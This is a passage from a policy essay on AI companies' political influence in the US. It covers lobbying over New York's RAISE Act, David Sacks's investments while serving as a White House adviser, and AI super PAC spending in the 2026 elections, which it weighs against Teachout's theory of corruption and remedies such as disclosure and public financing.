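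The objection is weaker on the question of who gets heard. Fortune (2026) reported that six large AI firms employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, one for every two members of Congress. A congressional aide who meets ten company experts for every outside critic may get a one-sided view even if everything the experts say is true. Tanglis and O'Grady want Congress to invest in regulators' technical capacity, which would make officials less dependent on company experts without restricting anyone's speech.

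### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

On June 12, 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers of powerful AI models to provide safety plans and incident reports. The bill then went to Governor Kathy Hochul. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). AI companies and start-ups urged major changes to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents.

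In December Hochul sent the bill back with the original text crossed out. People who had seen the replacement said it was nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The new text dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm and a requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce risk. The original bill could have stopped a release, whereas a disclosure law only requires companies to tell the public what they are doing.

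Hochul had signed a version by December 20. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that had backed the bill, said the law requires the largest developers to carry out enforceable safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and creates a state office to oversee them. The group's summary does not mention a ban on risky releases, but it still called the law a victory over Big Tech. Campaign groups tend to claim victories, but this suggests the companies did not get everything they might have wanted.

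The companies asked for SB 53's wording, and Governor Hochul proposed something very close to it. We would expect this whether she had sold them the change, they had persuaded her, or she had wanted matching laws in the two states all along. There is a respectable case for matching laws, since companies would have one set of rules to follow and Congress would have a clearer model to copy. Hochul's spokesperson said that New York's approach "should be a model for the nation".

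Whether this was corruption in Teachout's sense depends on why Hochul did it. Useful evidence would include messages in which her aides discussed donors alongside the bill's text, or a change of position soon after a promise of support. That same week, Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded largely by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and OpenAI's president, began running ads against Alex Bores, who helped write the bill and was running for Congress. Hochul had her own election coming up and might have noticed this pressure. But Axios reported no threat or promise to her, and the ads alone don't show that she was afraid.

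One would also need to know what the companies told Hochul. If a company warned her that the ban would drive AI research out of New York without believing it, the company would have failed to show the honesty that Teachout expects of citizens, even if Hochul acted in good faith.

A bright-line rule could help here without anyone having to judge the governor's motives. The state could require governors to publish their proposed rewrites and name every outsider who suggested wording. New Yorkers learned about this rewrite from unnamed sources. The rule fits Teachout's approach, though the idea is not hers, and it would also apply to the parents' groups and advocates who lobbied for the original bill.

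The same rule would be useful in Washington, where Anthropic circulated a draft of a federal AI bill in 2026. A company drafting its own regulation is in one way better than a company requesting changes to someone else's draft, though it sounds worse, because critics get specific words to attack if they see the draft in time. Anthropic's support for safeguards does not exempt it from suspicion. A testing requirement might cost little for a company that already runs the tests and a great deal for a smaller competitor. Anthropic may sincerely want the safeguards and also benefit from them, so the same questions apply to its bill as to Hochul's rewrite.

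### An investor in the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from about January 20, 2025. He served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year and keep a private job. Eight members of Congress wrote in a letter that he remained a general partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

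Sacks and his firm, Craft, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings by March 2025, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. That June, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo indicating that he was also selling his holdings in AI companies such as xAI and Meta. According to Gizmodo, The New York Times later found that Sacks and his firm still held 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies with ties to AI.

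Sacks could still work on AI policy because the White House had given him ethics waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, described them as "like a presidential pardon in advance", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months.

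Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold his stakes "at a substantial cost" and that the job had lost him money. He may well have lost money, but that doesn't show what he stood to gain from the investments he kept. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. According to the March 2025 waiver, however, as quoted in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the decision lay "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House, which only had to consult the ethics office. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who defended Sacks (Fortune, 2025).

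A better defense is that people who understand the AI industry tend to have money in it, and stakes in private start-ups are hard to sell quickly. If the government turned all these people away, its advice would be less well informed. Sacks may also have believed in light regulation regardless of what he owned. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, this is a case of regulatory capture, and Sacks would have given the same advice even if he had sold every share.

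Sacks is a much clearer case for the anti-corruption principle than the lobbyists are, because he was an official who helped direct public power and had a financial stake in the results. The principle applies whether or not he was sincere. Franklin had to ask Congress before he could keep the French king's diamonds, but Sacks got his permission from the White House, which wanted to hire him. A rule closer to the framers' would give the decision to Congress, or to an ethics office with the power to refuse.

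The 130-day limit on Sacks's service was also weak. The eight members of Congress calculated that he would have reached it on July 25, 2025, if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. He left the post on March 26, 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch and strongly opposes him. The group says that temporary officials count their own days and that no mechanism exists to remove those who overstay, which would weaken even a bright-line rule.

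Sacks remained influential after he left. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), dated March 25, the day before his departure, named him co-chair of this science and technology council, whose members include Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

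### Suppliers the government cannot easily replace

Governments can also come to depend on AI companies as suppliers. Teachout writes that democracy "cannot depend on Microsoft's goodwill" and that Google has "hoovered up gargantuan federal contracts". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that a few firms win large federal contracts. Tanglis and O'Grady report that Palantir, which sells surveillance and defense software, received $1 billion in federal contracts in 2025.

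Contract totals and market shares are poor guides to how much a government agency depends on an AI company. An agency that would need three years to move its records to another supplier is more dependent than one that could do it in a month, even if it pays far less. Settling the question would require knowing how long replacement would take, and whether any official has dropped a rule or an investigation for fear of losing a service.

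There is better evidence that the government depends on the industry's investment. The Revolving Door Project cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's finding that nearly all US economic growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centers. Although he ruled out a federal bailout, Sacks wrote later that year that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and that "We can't afford to go backwards". An official who believes this will hesitate to impose regulations that might slow the spending.

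An official who shields AI companies because he fears a recession is not necessarily corrupt by Teachout's definition, since he may be protecting the public from unemployment. Members of Parliament who voted with the Crown to keep their paid posts, by contrast, were protecting themselves. The official would be corrupt if, say, he shielded the companies only to keep the boom going until he was reelected. Lessig could object even without such a motive, on the ground that officials were answering to a few investors as well as to voters.

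Companies can also depend on the government, as ABC did when it suspended Kimmel. A company that needs federal contracts or tariff exceptions has reason to please the president. Teachout favors having many independent companies, because a government can pressure three owners more easily than three hundred. Madison made much the same argument for a large House of Representatives.

### Break-ups and public-utility duties

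Teachout endorses two remedies for the cloud from the Open Markets report. The first would require providers to offer fair and equal access at regulated rates and under public oversight, much as electric utilities do. The second would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud interests, since she thinks such essential services cannot coexist with monopoly ownership. Elsewhere she calls for breaking up Big Tech as a whole.

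These remedies come from traditions that Teachout contrasts in her 2026 essay. Louis Brandeis, the future Supreme Court justice, wanted to take monopolies apart. The writer Herbert Croly accepted big companies and wanted expert administrators to supervise them. Teachout sides with Brandeis, but regulating cloud prices would require the kind of experts Croly wanted. The companies would lobby those experts constantly, and some of the experts would hope to work for the companies later. By her theory, separation is therefore the better remedy, because anyone can check whether a company still owns both the servers and the AI service.

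The anti-monopoly movement has lost some sympathizers. Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement* is by a writer who argued for years that market power was harming the US economy, and who now thinks the cause "needs better standard-bearers". Another concern is economic: a company may build data centers partly to run its own AI products on them, and it might build fewer if it had to give up those products or rent to everyone at a regulated price. Mitchell and Farrell would probably not object to less construction, since they call the boom speculative.

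It is also unclear how much break-ups would reduce political influence. Rivals already lobby together when their interests match. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. If Amazon were split in two, both companies would want cheap electricity, but they would disagree about other things, which would at least let legislators hear more than one side. Breaking up the three cloud companies would also leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to lobby as they do now.

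Officials can also abuse the power to break up companies. A president could threaten to split a company whose platform carries criticism of him, then drop the case once the criticism disappears. Congress could limit such bargains by writing a general rule, such as one barring any company with more than a fifth of the cloud market from selling AI services that run on its own cloud.

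## AI super PACs and the 2026 elections

Beyond the lobbying of current officeholders, AI investors and executives spent heavily to influence who would be elected. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which took the count from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals.

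### Who pays for the networks

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

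The network's backers promised more than $100 million at its launch, and by February 2026 it planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Federal filings summarized in July by White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed that the network's three super PACs had raised less than that, $75.8 million, and had spent $24.7 million on independent expenditures.

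Public First began as a response to Leading the Future and wants stronger AI safeguards. It too has an arm for each party, both led by former members of Congress. Its filings contain much less information about its donors. By July its three super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million but spending $20.8 million. Super PACs must report big ad purchases within a day or two but can list their donors later, which probably explains part of the gap. The network's parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and need not name its donors publicly. By its own count, it had raised more than $80 million by June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), called Build American AI.

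Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first in February, it did not mention any limit on using it in elections, and reporters thought the money was for candidates. A spokesperson later told Transformer that the company had barred the money from being used in federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). In July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to help elect or defeat anyone at any level of government.

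A restricted gift can still help with elections indirectly. If Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift could cover that and free the $10 million for campaign ads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

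Meta started its own super PACs in 2025 to back state candidates friendly to the industry. The congressional totals here exclude spending on state races.

### A four-step case for calling it corruption

The case against this spending can be built from Teachout's definition of corruption, though the wording is not hers:

1. Legislators owe their judgment to the public.
2. An inducement can corrupt that judgment without any bargain.
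3. AI super PAC money is an inducement of this kind.
4. The law may therefore limit it.

Few people dispute that legislators owe the public their judgment, though people disagree about what that requires. Teachout concludes from Franklin's diamonds that an inducement can corrupt without a bargain, and the Supreme Court disagrees. Even if both claims are true and AI money works as an inducement, that isn't enough to justify a legal limit, because the limit must also do enough good to justify the loss of speech. Whether AI money works as an inducement is a factual question, and there is some evidence on it.

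*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes the best experiment on political money and access. In the summer of 2013, they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group lobbying for a bill to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices, all belonging to one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members. All of these members had given money to campaigns, but the emails called them "local campaign donors" for a random third of the offices and only "local constituents" for the rest. The emails did not suggest that any of them had given to the representative whose office was contacted.

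Among offices that knew about the donations, 12.5 percent offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent of offices that didn't know. For senior staff of any kind, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Offices that knew weren't more likely to offer a meeting at all (51.6 percent, compared with 56.7 percent), but their meetings were more often with senior people.

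The percentages are based on small numbers, 8 offices out of 64 compared with 3 out of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about votes. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups.

Still, the offices responded to a brief mention of unnamed donors, without being told how much they had given or to whom. They would probably pay at least as much attention to a man who had put $25 million into a super PAC. The evidence therefore supports the claim that political money buys access. The evidence that it changes what legislators do is weaker, since most earlier research on contributions found no clear effect. The Supreme Court does not count access as corruption, but in Teachout's view, a representative who gives donors her time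 in the hope of getting their money is already misusing her office.

### The race for New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. In *Alex Bores* (Bores, 2026), an essay published a week before the vote, he recalled learning the previous November that Leading the Future had made him its main target. Three weeks later it promised to spend at least $10 million against him. He wrote that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him, and that if they succeeded, politicians everywhere would avoid the subject of AI.

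Leading the Future said that it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, and that Bores was the candidate an AI company had bought. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told the Associated Press that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to elect him. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, denied that his group was Anthropic's tool and said it had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave anything. He called the race a fight between "two philosophical movements", each with wealthy supporters.

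The published totals for this race differ because they count different groups. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, somewhat less than it had threatened. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million together, which would put Public First's share closer to $13 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for Bores, but that figure covers every super PAC on the safety side. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, also backed Bores and had pledged about $3.5 million. On any of these counts, AI groups spent far more to help Bores than to stop him.

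He lost anyway to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. It is also hard to see what the group gained, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act too. Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way". On election night Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

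Nothing here shows that the spending swayed an official's judgment. Bores held his position under attack, and Lasher owed nothing to either network. If the spending corrupted anyone, it was probably a legislator in another state who read about the race and decided to work on something other than AI.

### The November results

Both networks mostly stayed out of close general-election races. Sledge calculated on October 29, five days before the vote, that 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

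The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had been called. The side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of them, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race alone. AI groups had spent money in nine of the twelve races:

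| Race | AI money, as reported by White | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
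| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

By these figures, about $7.6 million of AI money went to the losing side and $2.5 million to the winning side. Stan gives a higher sum for South Carolina, $4.8 million, all from Leading the Future's side. Leading the Future's candidates lost both of its races in the table. Public First did better, with wins for Rutinel and Ricketts and a loss for Marques. But eight of the nine Republicans in the table lost, whichever AI group had helped or opposed them, so the results may mostly reflect how badly Republicans did that night.

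### Do the defeats answer the charge?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the aim was to win close races, he was right. But losing candidates have no public power to misuse, so we can learn little from their defeats about corruption in Teachout's sense. The more relevant cases are the candidates who won and the politicians who never challenged the AI industry.

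A super PAC that spends $300,000 on a candidate who is certain to win does not change the election, and presumably it knows that. White thinks crypto super PACs spend this way to buy or reward loyalty, as well as to improve their win rates. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats fits the same pattern. An innocent explanation is that the network likes these candidates because they already agree with it. To distinguish the two explanations, it would help to know whether any of the candidates changed position on state AI laws, either after receiving the money or earlier in the hope of getting it.

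Deterrence is harder to see. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In a comparison that Kalla and Broockman borrow, police who counted only the robberies in which someone fired a gun would conclude that guns hardly matter. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the issue of AI. If so, the leaders may have feared the super PACs or noticed that voters had other priorities. A poll that Rogelberg cites ranked AI 29th among 39 issues.

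The defeats do weaken deterrence, because a threat that has failed in public is less frightening. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), a longer analysis published nine days later, argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that these PACs are now much less dominant. If the same holds for Leading the Future, which lost its biggest general-election bet, the charge of corruption by fear was stronger in January 2026 than it is now. That charge could quickly regain strength, since Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

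### Hard cases

Company money spent in support of stricter rules is the obvious test of whether people apply the principle fairly. Anthropic says that the policies it supports mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and are not for its own benefit. Critics suspect that they would help its business. A legislator's duty is the same whoever is right. A senator who votes for safety testing because she hopes Public First will support her has let a funder's wishes replace her own judgment, even if safety testing is a good idea. A senator who votes against it to please Leading the Future has done the same. Anthropic's motives matter to the separate question of whether it is behaving as a good citizen.

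Brockman and Amodei gave their own money, and a citizen with a sincere view about AI surely has a right to promote it. But their fortunes depend on their companies, and a legislator who fears a $25 million donor has no reason to care whether the money is personal or corporate. A rule that covered only companies would miss most of Leading the Future's largest donations.

AI investors can hide their motives by paying for ads that never mention AI. Suppose they want to defeat a candidate because of her AI safety bill, and they fund an ad about her immigration record. Even if the ad is accurate, the investors resemble the man in Teachout's example who praises a bridge for its public benefits when he wants it for his own profit. The government could hardly order them to talk about AI, but it could require the ad to name its largest donors, including those who gave through a nonprofit, so that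 viewers could guess why they funded it.

The hardest case for any law is a threat that nobody carries out. A state senator hears that a super PAC will spend $5 million against her if her bill advances, so she drops it. The super PAC then has no spending to report. On Teachout's view, the senator has been corrupted if she gave up a bill she believed in to keep her seat. Disclosure rules would not catch this, and neither would a prosecutor unless someone had proposed a deal. A cap on gifts to super PACs, like the one Maine's voters approved, would help a little, because a group that can accept only $5,000 from each donor cannot easily make a $5 million threat.

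### The defense of open political speech

This spending can also be described as citizens arguing in public about an important subject. Somin (2026), in *Buckley v. Valeo is Not What Ails American Democracy*, defends the 1976 ruling that protects independent spending and thinks the opposite decision would have made things worse. The New York race gives this view some support. Voters heard from both sides, learned from the candidates' rivals who was paying, and chose someone neither network had backed. A spending cap in 2026 would have restricted Andreessen, but also people who think advanced AI is dangerous and had few other ways to reach a national audience quickly.

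This argument is a strong defense of the ads, but a weaker one of the private promise or threat that comes before an ad, since voters hear neither. Its point about openness also fails when the money passes through a 501(c)(4). New York was also unusual. In most races only one of the networks was active, so a state legislator who faces $2 million in attack ads cannot count on a rival billionaire to pay for the reply.

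### Overturning the rulings, and paying for campaigns publicly

Overturning *Citizens United*, as reformers often propose, would on its own change AI companies' election spending less than they might expect. Congress could again forbid companies to pay for campaign ads, but the terms of Anthropic's gifts already exclude that use, and the ban would not apply to the personal fortunes behind Leading the Future. The reversal would also undermine the later ruling that created super PACs, so Congress could probably cap gifts to them. Andreessen could then no longer give a super PAC $25 million, but he could still spend that much on ads himself.

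Overturning *Buckley* would let Congress cap what Brockman or Amodei spends on a House race. Lessig traces the Court's insistence on quid pro quo corruption to that case rather than to *Citizens United*. Overturning it might also let Congress limit what rich candidates spend on their own campaigns. The Preamble's *Money in Politics Is Not the Supreme Court's to Decide* explains that the law at issue in *Buckley* had limited this spending. An old worry about letting incumbents write the rules is that they could set the cap so low that challengers never become known.

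According to The Nation (2026), the Court is unlikely to overrule *Citizens United* in the foreseeable future. The alternative, a constitutional amendment, is not close either, since the states have ratified only two in the last half century. *A New Era of Reform* (Waldman, 2026), written two weeks after the midterms, proposes an amendment, a ban aimed at contractors, and public financing based on small donations.

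Teachout has particularly emphasized public financing. In *Countering ‘Citizens United’ With a Dose of Zephyr Teachout*, a Nation article published after her 2014 book, she welcomed talk of constitutional change but warned against confusing it with "the importance of a public financing system". Such systems already operate in 15 states. New York City's, which helped Zohran Mamdani win the mayoralty in 2025, matches small donations eight to one with public money, so a $50 donation is worth $450 to the candidate.

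Public financing can make the threat of super PAC attacks less frightening to legislators, though it would not have kept AI money out of Bores's race. If 4,000 donors each give a legislator $50 and the state matches their donations eight to one, she has $1.8 million. In many districts that is enough to answer the ads without asking another AI company for help. However, a state may not give a candidate extra public money whenever a super PAC attacks, because the Supreme Court rejected an Arizona scheme of that kind in 2011.
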